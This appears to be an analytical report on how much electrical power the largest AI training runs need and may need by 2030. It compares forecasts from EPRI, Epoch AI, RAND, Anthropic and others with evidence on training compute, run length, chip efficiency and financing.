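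Competition also discourages long runs. In a comment on the Harvard study, an Epoch AI researcher wrote that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late, but still expected a ceiling of about a year to hold. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a six-week delay to his company's next model "very substantial" because the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). Extending a run from 100 to 200 days adds more than 14 weeks. The developer could keep its release date by starting earlier, but would then have to settle the model's design before the latest experiments were finished.

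Developers also need chips for experiments. Google's *Determine the number of steps for each training run*, a guide for engineers, advises against training for as long as the budget allows. It suggests that many shorter experiments may tune a model better, and that developers save the longest runs for models they hope to launch. A long run also leaves more time for failures. Sevilla and colleagues cite Meta's logbook for OPT, a 2022 language model, which shows that engineers could not train for more than a day or two without a failure that needed manual repair.

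Electricity prices have little effect on the trade-off between a run's length and its peak power, because AI chips cost far more than the electricity they use in a year. A reader of *The longest training run* on the forum LessWrong objected that the theory ignores the cost of power, which can exceed the price of a cheap chip within a year. In the 10 GW example, however, each GPU costs about $41,000 with its share of the rack. Its electricity, including cooling, costs about $1,800 a year at three quarters of peak power and the reader's price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

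### Why "length" is becoming harder to define

Sevilla and colleagues' simplest case assumes a fixed set of chips, but Epoch AI now believes that developers can add chips during a run with some engineering effort. Google has already automated the related task of continuing a run with fewer chips when some fail. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that the system maintains about 97% of its normal speed until the chips recover. Each change delays training by tens of seconds, compared with ten minutes or more if training has to wait for replacements.

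Most developers still have to stop and restart a run to change the number of chips, according to *LiveR* (2026), which proposes a way to do it without stopping. Setting up just 32 GPUs again can take nearly a minute, and a frontier cluster may take much longer. But in a run that lasts months, adding a large block of chips is worth a pause of a few hours.

Adding chips during a run makes a longer run more attractive, but it also means that lengthening the run lowers peak power by less. Suppose a developer spreads the 24,000 GWh over 200 days and steadily expands the cluster, so that its power rises from 2.5 to 7.5 GW. The average is 5 GW, as in the table, but the peak is 7.5 GW, so doubling the run's length lowers the peak by only a quarter.

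Reinforcement learning creates a similar problem, because it follows pretraining and can use a different number of chips. If each phase takes half the energy, as the equal split of computation in Grok 4 roughly suggests, a developer could spend 50 days on pretraining at 10 GW and 150 days on reinforcement learning at 3.3 GW. The run would last 200 days but have the same peak power as a 100-day run that used the same total energy at constant power.

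A run's starting date can be unclear when one model is built from another. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the software company Cursor made a coding model from Kimi K2.5, a finished model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Cursor pretrained it further, mostly on code, and then applied reinforcement learning. The run could reasonably be dated from Moonshot's first training step or from Cursor's. Epoch AI leaves such models out of its trend to avoid this problem, but this also excludes some models with long training histories.

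A developer can do the same with its own models, releasing one version and then training it further for the next. Cursor gave a smaller model different amounts of further pretraining and found that the gains carried over into reinforcement learning, which suggests that the extra training is useful. Successive releases remove much of the commercial disadvantage of a long run, since customers don't have to wait until the end for a new model.

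A model's design can become outdated during a long run. Some choices, such as the basic architecture, are hard to change once training has begun, and a rival that starts later can make better ones. Other parts can be improved during the run. Members of the research group EleutherAI's online forum, consulted for the Harvard study, said that developers sometimes adopt new methods during training and that OpenAI even changed hardware partway through GPT-4's run, though the claim about OpenAI is hearsay. Still, the nine-month limit probably depends more on how long a basic design remains competitive than on how long a cluster can work on one model.

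### When runs stop getting longer

Longer runs have allowed developers to increase training compute without a matching increase in power. Epoch AI attributes the growth of frontier training compute since 2018, about 4.2-fold a year, to runs becoming 1.53 times longer each year, the number of chips growing by a factor of 1.69, and each chip becoming 1.41 times faster. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth. More and faster chips alone would have raised compute by a factor of 2.4 to 2.7 a year. This is a range because, due to gaps in the data, the three factors don't multiply exactly to 4.2.

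EPRI uses a simple relation to connect these trends to power:

growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in length × growth in chip efficiency).

In its example, compute grows fourfold a year, run length by 26% and chip efficiency by 40%, so power grows by a factor of 2.27 a year. If runs stop getting longer, power must grow faster or compute must grow more slowly. The table shows both cases, with chip efficiency still improving by 40% a year.

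| | Compute growth per year | Power growth per year | Compute after five years | Power after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length grows 26% a year | 4× | 2.27× | 1,000× | 60× |
| Length stops, compute keeps its pace | 4× | 2.86× | 1,000× | 190× |
| Length stops, power keeps its pace | 3.2× | 2.27× | 320× | 60× |

The period between GPT-4 and Grok 3 resembles the second row. Runs hardly lengthened, training compute kept growing more than fourfold a year, and the power of the largest run rose from 22 MW to about 150 MW, or 2.7-fold a year. Two models from different companies are weak evidence for a general rule, but xAI clearly increased compute by using a larger cluster rather than a much longer run.

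Developers may find that harder to repeat. A draft analysis, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, estimates that the compute used for frontier runs has been growing about 2.4-fold a year, close to the 2.3-fold growth in the world's stock of Nvidia chips. To grow much faster than that stock, the largest runs would have to take an ever larger share of all chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes a pause in the growth of pretraining partly to a shortage of GPUs and partly to cheaper ways of improving models. Epoch AI warns that a limit on run length could slow the growth of compute instead of speeding up the growth of power.

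A developer that cannot get more power can still lengthen its runs somewhat. Going from 100 to 270 days gives it 2.7 times as much training compute from the same cluster. But it can make that gain only once, and when compute is growing fourfold a year, a factor of 2.7 equals less than nine months of growth.

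## Forecasts of the largest run's power through 2030

A starting point and the growth rates of compute, chip efficiency and run length are enough to project the power of the largest run. EPRI published such a projection in August 2025, based on research by Epoch AI. It forecast that the largest run would need 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030. These figures are the facility capacity needed for a single run, at one site or several. At 16 GW, one run would need more than 1% of all US generating capacity, which is about 1,300 GW.

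### How the 4 to 16 GW range arises

The model divides growth in compute by growth in chip efficiency and growth in run length. It uses these ranges:

| Quantity | Growth per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.2-fold (3.6 to 4.9) | Trend among frontier models since 2018 |
| Chip efficiency | 33 to 52% | 33% is the average of two historical estimates, 26% and 40%; 52% adds a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic over five years |
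| Run length | 10 to 20% | Judgment that competition will slow the earlier growth of 25 to 50% |

Only the range for compute is a confidence interval taken from data. EPRI describes the two efficiency figures as plausible scenarios, not limits. The middle values give

4.2 ÷ (1.42 × 1.15) ≈ 2.6,

so power grows about 2.6-fold a year.

To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers ran a Monte Carlo simulation that repeatedly drew a random value for each of the three rates and calculated the growth in power. The median was 2.6-fold a year, and 80% of the results fell between 2.2 and 2.9. If all three ranges are 90% intervals, compute growth accounts for roughly four fifths of the variance and run length for less than a tenth.

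The simulation varies the growth rates but not the starting point, which is almost as uncertain. The researchers did not start from Grok 3's 150 MW. They fitted a trend line to models that ranked among the five largest when they came out and whose power they could estimate. They then raised the line to about the 80th percentile of the spread around it, to represent the largest run instead of a typical one. The raised line reaches about 80 MW at the start of 2025. EPRI's main text gives the baseline as around 100 MW, but the published range of 4 to 16 GW follows from 80. The table shows the power in January 2030 for three starting points:

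| Power in January 2025 | Growing 2.2-fold a year | 2.6-fold | 2.9-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 MW (trend line) | 4.1 GW | 9.5 GW | 16.4 GW |
| 100 MW | 5.2 GW | 11.9 GW | 20.5 GW |
| 150 MW (Grok 3) | 7.7 GW | 17.8 GW | 30.8 GW |

A trend line is a safer base for a forecast than a single run, which may have been unusually large for its time. But few developers disclose enough for others to estimate their power use, so the line may miss other large runs. EPRI thinks it unlikely that any model released by August 2025 needed much more power to train than Grok 3 or Grok 4. The best starting point is probably between 80 and 150 MW, which would put the middle forecast at 10 to 18 GW.

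"By 2030" here means the start of that year. Another year of 2.6-fold growth would raise 9.5 GW to 25 GW by the end of 2030. The trend also tracks published models, which come out months after their training runs begin. A model released in January 2030 after a 200-day run would need the power to be available by mid-2029.

### The slower historical trend

EPRI also gives a more conservative forecast of about 4 GW in 2030, the bottom of the main range. It extends the trend from 2018 to 2025, when the power of the largest runs grew 2.2-fold a year. A separate dataset of AI supercomputers shows even slower growth, at 1.95-fold a year. Starting from 80 MW, that rate would lead to only 2.3 GW in 2030.

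The main forecast is higher mostly because it assumes that runs will lengthen more slowly while compute keeps growing 4.2-fold a year. EPRI warns that compute, efficiency and run length are not independent, so compute growth may slow instead. With the middle values for efficiency and run length, power growth of 2.2-fold a year corresponds to compute growth of 3.6-fold, the bottom of the confidence interval for compute. After five years at that rate, the largest run would use less than half the computation in the main forecast.

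In the formula, a more efficient chip reduces the power of a run, but a developer short of electricity might instead use the chip to do more computation with the same number of gigawatts. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic could have the same effect, since it increases the work each chip does as well as the work per watt.

If better chips and longer runs strongly drive growth in compute, the simulation's range is too wide. Its highest results combine fast growth in compute with slow growth in efficiency and run length, and its lowest results combine slow growth in compute with fast growth in the other two. Both combinations would be less likely. Power would tend to grow at the rate developers have been expanding their clusters, which favors the historical trend.

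Two points also favor keeping the factors separate. Compute growth has stayed near fourfold a year since 2018, even though the kinds of models that developers train have changed greatly. And it cannot jump as soon as better chips arrive, because a larger run needs more training data and more preliminary experiments.

### Cross-checks from compute and from the industry's total

The conversion formula provides a check that does not depend on the trend line for power. If Grok 3's compute of 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP grows 4.2-fold a year for five years, the largest run of early 2030 will take

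4 × 10<sup>26</sup> × 4.2<sup>5</sup> ≈ 5.2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP.

That is about ten times the compute of the 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP run that needed 10.5 GW for 100 days on GB200 racks. On the same racks at the same 30% utilization, the larger run would need 110 GW for 100 days or 55 GW for 200 days. Runs would reach 200 days in 2030 if they started at 100 days and lengthened by 15% a year. If chip efficiency improves by 33% a year, it rises 4.2-fold in five years, which cuts the 200-day requirement to about 13 GW. Using a 52% annual improvement instead would count the switch to 8-bit arithmetic twice, because the GB200 calculation already includes it.

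Scaling up from Grok 3's own power in the same way gives a similar answer. Its 150 MW and 120 days lead to 28 GW if chip efficiency improves by 33% a year, or 14 GW if the move to 8-bit arithmetic also doubles it. The forecasts therefore depend heavily on the gain from 8-bit arithmetic, which developers may get only in part.

All these results are above the middle forecast of 9.5 GW because they start from Grok 3. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in the same month, and EPRI estimates from little public information that its training took around 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Starting from that figure halves the 13 GW result to less than 7 GW. The check supports a range of roughly 7 to 14 GW, but it cannot confirm the growth rates because they come from the forecast.

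EPRI's estimate for the whole industry offers a rough limit from above. It considers 100 GW of AI power capacity worldwide plausible by 2030, and Epoch AI describes current AI power use as split about equally between training, experiments and serving users. Another forecast that EPRI cites puts the compute of all training runs in 2030 at about five times that of the largest. If the largest run lasts 200 days, it occupies its chips for 55% of the year, so all training together would need on average

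5 × 0.55 ≈ 2.7 times the power of the largest run.

A third of 100 GW would then allow a largest run of about 12 GW. EPRI's estimates of the worldwide total range from 60 to 140 GW, depending on how fast investment and chip production grow, which would limit the largest run to between 7 and 17 GW. A 16 GW run would therefore probably require the fastest growth in the industry as a whole, unless training takes a larger share than it does now.

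### The largest campus instead of the largest run

For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on 500 AI supercomputers that operated between 2019 and 2025, each on one contiguous campus. They estimated trends from the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up. The power those systems needed, including cooling, grew by a factor of about two each year (90% confidence interval 1.6 to 2.2).

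The forecast extends that trend from xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips and needed about 300 MW in March 2025:

| Date | Power of the leading system | Chips | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 (actual) | 300 MW | 200,000 | $7 billion |
| June 2026 | 600 MW | 300,000 | $14 billion |
| June 2027 | 1 GW | 500,000 | $25 billion |
| June 2028 | 2 GW | 800,000 | $50 billion |
| June 2029 | 5 GW | 1.3 million | $100 billion |
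| June 2030 | 9 GW | 2 million | $200 billion |

Power in the table doubles about every 13 months, but applying the full confidence interval to 300 MW gives a range of 3.5 to 19 GW for June 2030. The forecast also depends heavily on the starting system. The leading system in the dataset in June 2024 was a Meta cluster that needed 40 MW, and doubling that every 13 months would give less than 2 GW in 2030. Colossus may have been ahead of the trend, or the dataset may have missed larger systems in 2024, since it covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

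So far the trend has been too low. The trend line was at about 870 MW in November 2026, but Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2 had 946 MW of IT power, or about 1.3 GW with cooling and electrical losses.

A training run on a 9 GW campus may use less than 9 GW. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company-owned systems consistently had about ten times the computing speed that the largest runs needed. Part of that gap arises because the comparison uses each system's speed in its fastest number format, even if developers trained in a slower one. Still, the forecast is best read as the most power a single-site run could use if its developer gave it the whole campus.

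If supercomputers grew at this pace, training compute would stay on trend only if the largest runs kept getting 40% longer each year. Those runs would last 16 months in 2030, which is longer than the theoretical limits allow. Pilz and colleagues do not adjust for this, but they doubt that one site could get 9 GW, the output of nine nuclear reactors, and expect companies to spread runs over several locations.

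A 2025 report by the RAND Corporation, a US research organization, reached a similar figure. It estimated that training could demand up to 1 GW at a single location by 2028 and 8 GW by 2030, according to TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*. Pilz was also the RAND report's lead author, so the agreement adds little independent support.

### Faster forecasts from Aschenbrenner and Anthropic

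The best-known early forecast was much steeper. In his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected the largest training cluster to need about 1 GW around 2026, 10 GW around 2028 and 100 GW around 2030, which is 3.2-fold growth a year. His 2026 figure was about right for the largest campus, though not necessarily for a training run. His 2030 figure equals the 100 GW that EPRI considers plausible for all AI data centers worldwide.

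Anthropic (2025) projected in a March submission to the White House that training a single frontier model would require about 5 GW by 2027, which is close to Aschenbrenner's pace. "Networked computing clusters" would draw this power, not necessarily at one site. Going from Grok 3's 150 MW to 5 GW in mid-2027 would require power to grow fourfold a year. If compute grows 4.2-fold a year, better chips and longer runs would then contribute almost none of that growth.

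Four months later, Anthropic gave a slower schedule in *Build AI in America* (2025), which anticipates data centers of 2 GW for a single run in 2027 and 5 GW in 2028. It multiplies the 5 GW by "a handful" of leading US developers to get 20 to 25 GW for frontier training in 2028. To reach 5 GW in mid-2028, power would have to grow 2.7-fold a year from Grok 3's level, which is within EPRI's range. The schedule is about a year ahead of EPRI's middle forecast, mainly because its starting point is higher.

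Anthropic knows its own plans better than any outside forecaster, and it says its internal projections agree with the 5 GW figure. But it published neither a method nor a range. It also used both documents to ask the US government for faster permits and grid connections, and a high forecast strengthened that request. The July schedule applies only if the United States "unlocks its energy sector's potential". No single campus on Epoch AI's November 2026 list would meet that schedule. The largest that Epoch AI projects for 2028, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, has 2.3 GW of IT power, or about 2.7 GW in total.

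### What changed in 2026

In July 2026, Ostrovsky wrote that training a frontier model could require 10 GW by the end of the decade if trends continue. The article gives no calculation, but annual doubling from Grok 3's 150 MW at the start of 2025 would reach 9.6 GW at the end of 2030. Ostrovsky's 10 GW is close to this historical trend and well below the 25 GW that EPRI's middle growth rate would give by then.

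Ostrovsky puts total demand from US AI data centers at 100 GW by the end of the decade, compared with EPRI's projection of just over 50 GW. Much of the difference may arise because EPRI's projection runs only to the end of 2029. Another year at its growth rates of 60 to 70% would bring 50 GW to 80 or 85 GW.

Newer campus data suggest faster growth than Pilz and colleagues found. The record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024 (a 2.3-fold increase each year), according to a September 2026 analysis listed on Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. That period is short and begins just before Colossus opened. At the same pace, the record would rise from New Carlisle's 1,037 MW in November 2026 to about 3.6 GW in spring 2028, more than any campus on Epoch AI's list is due to have by then. The list includes only projects already under construction, so a larger site could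 still appear, but there would be little time to build it.

### The forecasts side by side

The table shows all the forecasts as facility power. The figures for EPRI and for Pilz and colleagues are for January of each year and are calculated from their growth rates. The other forecasts give only a year. The last column shows when each forecast reaches 5 GW.

| Forecast | What it measures | 2028 | 2030 | Reaches 5 GW |
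|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Largest training cluster | 10 GW | 100 GW | 2027 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 supply estimate | One run | not given | over 5 GW | by 2030 |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | One run, networked clusters | not given | not given | 2027 |
| RAND, 2025, quoted by TweakTown | Training at one location | up to 1 GW | up to 8 GW | 2029 |
| Pilz and colleagues, 2025 | Largest campus | 1.8 GW | 6.6 GW | mid-2029 |
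| Anthropic, July 2025 | Data center for one run | 5 GW | not given | 2028 |
| EPRI, August 2025, main model | One run | 1.4 GW (0.9 to 2.0) | 9.5 GW (4.1 to 16.4) | spring 2029 |
| EPRI, August 2025, historical trend | One run | 0.9 GW | 4.1 GW | spring 2030 |
| Cross-check from Grok 3's compute | One run | not calculated | 13 GW | not calculated |
| Ostrovsky, July 2026 | One run | not given | 10 GW (end of decade) | not given |

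The forecasts for 2030, excluding Aschenbrenner's, differ by a factor of about three, or four with the full EPRI range. This is a modest disagreement about timing, because a run whose power grows 2.6-fold a year goes from 4 to 16 GW in less than 18 months. The forecast dates for reaching 5 GW all fall between 2027 and 2030, and those based on a published method are 2029 or 2030.

Differences in growth rates explain most of the gap between Aschenbrenner and the rest. Over five years, 3.2-fold annual growth multiplies power by more than 300, while twofold growth multiplies it by 32. The rates differ partly because the forecasters expect different gains in chip efficiency. Aschenbrenner's power figures rise in step with the number of H100-equivalents, tenfold every two years, so they show no gain in efficiency. EPRI's model assumes that efficiency improves by at least 33% a year, which lowers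 its power projections.

EPRI's forecast of 9.5 GW and Pilz and colleagues' forecast of 9 GW are close largely by coincidence. EPRI starts from an 80 MW run and applies faster growth, while Pilz and colleagues start from a 300 MW campus and apply slower growth. Their dates are also about five months apart. The two forecasts are not independent, because Epoch AI's researchers worked on both and both draw on Epoch AI's data.

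A model released in January 2030 would begin its 200-day training run in about June 2029, when the largest campus in the world would have 5 GW on the trend of Pilz and colleagues. If the run needs 9.5 GW, even a developer that used that whole campus for one model would need at least one more site of nearly the same size.

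## Whether compute and chip efficiency are growing as forecast

EPRI's middle forecast, 9.5 GW for a single training run at the start of 2030, assumes that training compute keeps growing 4.2-fold a year and that chip efficiency improves by 33 to 52% a year, including the gain from 8-bit arithmetic. Nearly two years of newer evidence shows that chips have improved about as fast as expected, but that the compute of the largest known run has probably fallen behind the forecast.

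### The case for fourfold growth

Developers pay for larger runs because larger runs have reliably produced better models. Researchers call this pattern a scaling law, and EPRI notes that it has held over many orders of magnitude of compute.

The growth has also continued despite large changes in what developers train. It began in the early 2010s, when many of the leading models recognized images, and persisted after language models became dominant around 2020. It slowed from 6.7-fold a year before 2018 to 4.2-fold a year since.

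More efficient algorithms haven't reduced total training compute so far. Ho and colleagues (2024), whom EPRI cites, estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year, but developers have used the savings to train more capable models. The Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model matched Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with about 10% of the compute, on a cluster that needed only about 3 MW. In early 2025, DeepSeek's next model, R1, led to a debate about whether AI companies still needed so many chips, but every US hyperscaler then announced a substantial increase in AI investment for the year.

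Developers can use compute for reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. OpenAI reports that its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, improve consistently with more reinforcement learning compute, so total compute could keep growing even if pretraining compute did not.

### Why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

Before GPT-5, OpenAI increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-number version of GPT. At that rate, GPT-5 would have used about 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. But GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which EPRI roughly estimates at 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

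Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a change in how developers could best use compute. They used to spend about 100 times as much on pretraining as on post-training, which covers all later training, including reinforcement learning. Around September 2024, they found methods that made post-training far more productive. In Epoch AI's illustration, developers could now match a model built with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training.

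That explains how OpenAI could use less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI didn't have time. Post-training needs many trial runs, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, as well as problems and data that people have to design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming.

Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary because post-training can grow without adding much to total compute only while it is small. Suppose pretraining takes 100 units of compute and post-training takes one. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, the total would rise from 101 units to 110 after four months, 200 after eight and 1,100 after twelve. Once post-training is large, its growth has to slow or the compute for the whole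 run has to grow with it. Epoch AI expected the rapid phase to last not much more than a year, and predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5.

According to Epoch AI, the dip was part of a broader trend, caused by developers putting their limited compute into post-training. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its compute. But a forecast of peak power depends only on the largest run, and the largest models are often not the best ones. The compute used for the largest models grew about fivefold a year. Grok 4, which xAI released a month before GPT-5, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

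But Grok 4 is also evidence against continued growth. Transformer reports that xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, but that it wasn't judged markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements, in which case the result is weak evidence about the effect of scale. Still, in mid-2026, Epoch AI listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, although a year of growth at the forecast rate should have produced one of 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

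### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. A *New York Times* graphic based on Epoch AI's estimates puts its training compute at nearly 10<sup>27</sup> operations, according to Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives the same figure and adds the graphic's estimate of 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations for GPT-1 in 2018. Info Data puts Astra's compute at more than 50 million times GPT-1's, or about 9 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

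Epoch AI's prediction was therefore right. Astra used about five times as much compute as GPT-4.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". But a fivefold increase in 18 months is slower than forecast. The table rounds Astra up to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP and compares it with four earlier models.

| Earlier model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Growth per year to Astra | September 2026 level at 4.2-fold growth |
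|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3.0× | 3.1 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 2.9× | 1.8 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 1.8× | 3.7 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 1.8× | 2.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> |

Based on the two Grok models, the largest known training run is 8 to 11 months behind the trend. The growth rate of 1.8 times a year probably exaggerates the slowdown, because its starting point is a model from a company that scaled up unusually early. The rate since GPT-4, three times a year, covers a longer period and is a better guide.

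Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling the training run the company's first on more than 100,000 GPUs. The same article elsewhere describes Huang's chips as server racks, but 100,000 racks would hold 7.2 million GPUs and need about 20 GW.

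The number of chips fits the compute estimate, though Epoch AI may have used Huang's figure to make that estimate. At 30% utilization in 8-bit arithmetic, 100,000 GB200s would do 10<sup>27</sup> operations in 77 days. In 16-bit arithmetic at Grok 3's 39%, they would need 119 days. Both are normal lengths for a frontier run.

At 2,500 to 2,900 watts per GPU, depending on the cooling, 100,000 GPUs would need 250 to 290 MW of facility power. This is a minimum, since both men said the cluster had "more than" that many. EPRI's model, which starts from 80 MW in January 2025, forecasts about 300 MW for September 2026 at the low end of its range and 395 MW in the middle. Power has roughly doubled each year since GPT-4, which used 22 MW. Astra's power is close to this slower historical trend, which leads to 4 GW in 2030, and well below the main forecast.

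If compute kept tripling every year, and efficiency and run length improved at EPRI's middle rates, the largest run would need only about 2 GW at the start of 2030.

A lack of computing capacity at single sites doesn't explain the shortfall. Lee calculated that in December 2025 Microsoft's Atlanta site could complete about 70 GPT-4-sized training runs in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4 took. One run using the whole site for that long would have reached 1.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, 50% more than Astra. Developers had other uses for the chips, including experiments.

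The next runs could catch up with the power forecast. Huang wrote that another 400,000 GPUs were "coming online next". He probably meant OpenAI's Abilene campus, because he was replying to the head of Crusoe, which built it, and EPRI reported in 2025 that OpenAI planned to install 400,000 Blackwell GPUs there. A run that used all of them for as long as Astra's lasted would reach about 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP and need 1.0 to 1.2 GW. If OpenAI released the resulting model in the second half of 2027, the run's power would match EPRI's middle forecast, but its compute would be less than half the amount needed to stay on the trend from Grok 4. Huang sells the chips, and he didn't say that OpenAI would use them for a single run.

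Another projection looks harder to meet. In November 2025, Epoch AI wrote that if the trend held, the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Astra's cluster had about 250,000 H100-equivalents, and 400,000 GPUs would be equivalent to about a million H100s.

### What secrecy hides

All of this depends on a few numbers that developers don't publish. Epoch AI marks many of the estimates in its list of models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP as low-precision. It inferred the compute for Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 Anthropic model, from benchmark scores.

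That method is a poor test of whether compute is still growing, because it assumes that a better model took more compute. It would have missed the drop in compute from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, since GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks. Estimates based on chips and run lengths avoid this problem, but they rely on facts that usually come from executives' interviews and posts.

If Astra's training compute were 2.6 times the estimate, Astra would be back on the trend from Grok 4. The chip count makes that unlikely, since 100,000 GPUs at 30% utilization would need 200 days, but not impossible, since a larger cluster or better utilization would shorten the run. Another company may also have trained a larger model without revealing its size. The evidence is therefore good enough to say that the largest known run is behind schedule, but it is much weaker for the largest run, known or not.

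Even a developer with all the facts might not know which compute to count toward a model's training total. Epoch AI gives the example of a large model that generates training data for a smaller one. Including the compute used to train the larger model could make the smaller model's total several times higher, without changing the power drawn at any one time.

### Chips and money

The world's chip supply is growing more slowly than the forecast for training compute. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in total capacity will eventually slow to match.

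With runs lengthening by 15% a year, the largest run would then have to increase its share of the world's chips by 46% a year. Its current share is small enough to allow this. Epoch AI counted roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by late 2025, and Astra's cluster would be less than 2% of that total. After five years of growth at that rate, the share would be about a tenth.

Money is a tighter limit. Epoch AI estimates that capital costs are typically $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for the building, its equipment, labor and land. With 14% more power for other computing equipment and a peak PUE of 1.35, each gigawatt of server power requires 1.54 GW of facility power, so the capital cost is about $29 billion per gigawatt of facility power.

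| Run | Facility power | Capital cost at $29 billion per GW |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 0.25 to 0.29 GW | $7 to 8 billion |
| EPRI, 2030, low | 4.1 GW | $120 billion |
| EPRI, 2030, middle | 9.5 GW | $280 billion |
| EPRI, 2030, high | 16.4 GW | $480 billion |

For comparison, the hyperscalers' combined capital spending exceeded $370 billion in 2025, according to EPRI. The developer can spread the cost over later uses of the cluster, but someone has to finance it before the training run starts.

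The cost of the largest run's cluster would have to grow 2.9-fold a year to get from Astra to the middle forecast. Cottier and colleagues (2024), cited by EPRI, found that the cost of frontier training had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, the budget would pay for a cluster of about 5 GW at the start of 2030, near the bottom of EPRI's range.

Even 2.4-fold growth may be hard to finance. Epoch AI found that the hyperscalers' capital spending was on trend to exceed their cash inflows by the end of 2026, after which they would have to borrow or raise money from investors. But in a case study of Anthropic, it concluded that financing was unlikely to be that company's immediate obstacle. EPRI expects fourfold growth in compute to end "almost certainly by the 2030s" and does not rule out an earlier end.

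Developers can also choose to slow down, as Anthropic did in November 2026 when it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. At the forecast growth rate, however, six weeks adds only about 18% to a run's compute.

### Two measures of chip efficiency

The two estimates of annual improvement in chip efficiency, 26% and 40%, come from different sets of chips. Hobbhahn and colleagues (2023), whom EPRI cites, studied 47 GPUs used for machine learning between 2010 and 2023 and found that efficiency improved 26% a year, with a confidence interval of 23 to 29%. The 40% estimate is based on only nine chips, all widely used for AI, and has a much wider interval of 30 to 60%.

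The larger dataset gives a more precise estimate, but a less relevant one, because it includes many GPUs that nobody would choose for a frontier run. The smaller one covers the right chips, but one or two unusual products could shift the result. The choice between them matters over five years, because efficiency would rise 3.2-fold at 26% a year and 5.4-fold at 40%. The same run would therefore need 1.7 times as much power at the lower rate.

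Chips released since the H100 don't clearly show whether efficiency is growing as forecast. Nvidia's B200 does 62% more arithmetic per watt than the H100 and came out two years later, a gain of 27% a year. Google's sixth-generation TPU is 67% more efficient than the TPU v5e, which came out 13 months earlier, a gain of about 60% a year. Nvidia has also advertised a 25-fold gain for the B200, but this applies to particular inference tasks and has little relevance to large training runs.

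Either rate is plausible given the longer history of computing. According to EPRI, computers of all kinds have become 30 to 55% more energy efficient each year since 1950, and microprocessors are at least a decade from their physical limits.

### What the record sites imply

Data centers offer another check. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since the launch of Colossus 1 in 2024. It rose from 80,000 H100-equivalents at a Google site in Nebraska in August 2024 to 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio in May 2026. The record for IT power, also from Epoch AI, has doubled every ten months. In annual terms, computing capacity has grown 3.28-fold and power 2.30-fold, so capacity per watt has improved by

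3.28 ÷ 2.30 ≈ 1.43, or 43% a year.

That seems to favor the higher estimate, but the result is very sensitive to rounding. The improvement would be 26% a year if the true doubling times were 7.5 and 9.5 months, and 63% if they were 6.5 and 10.5 months. The two records can also belong to different sites at the same time, as they did in autumn 2026.

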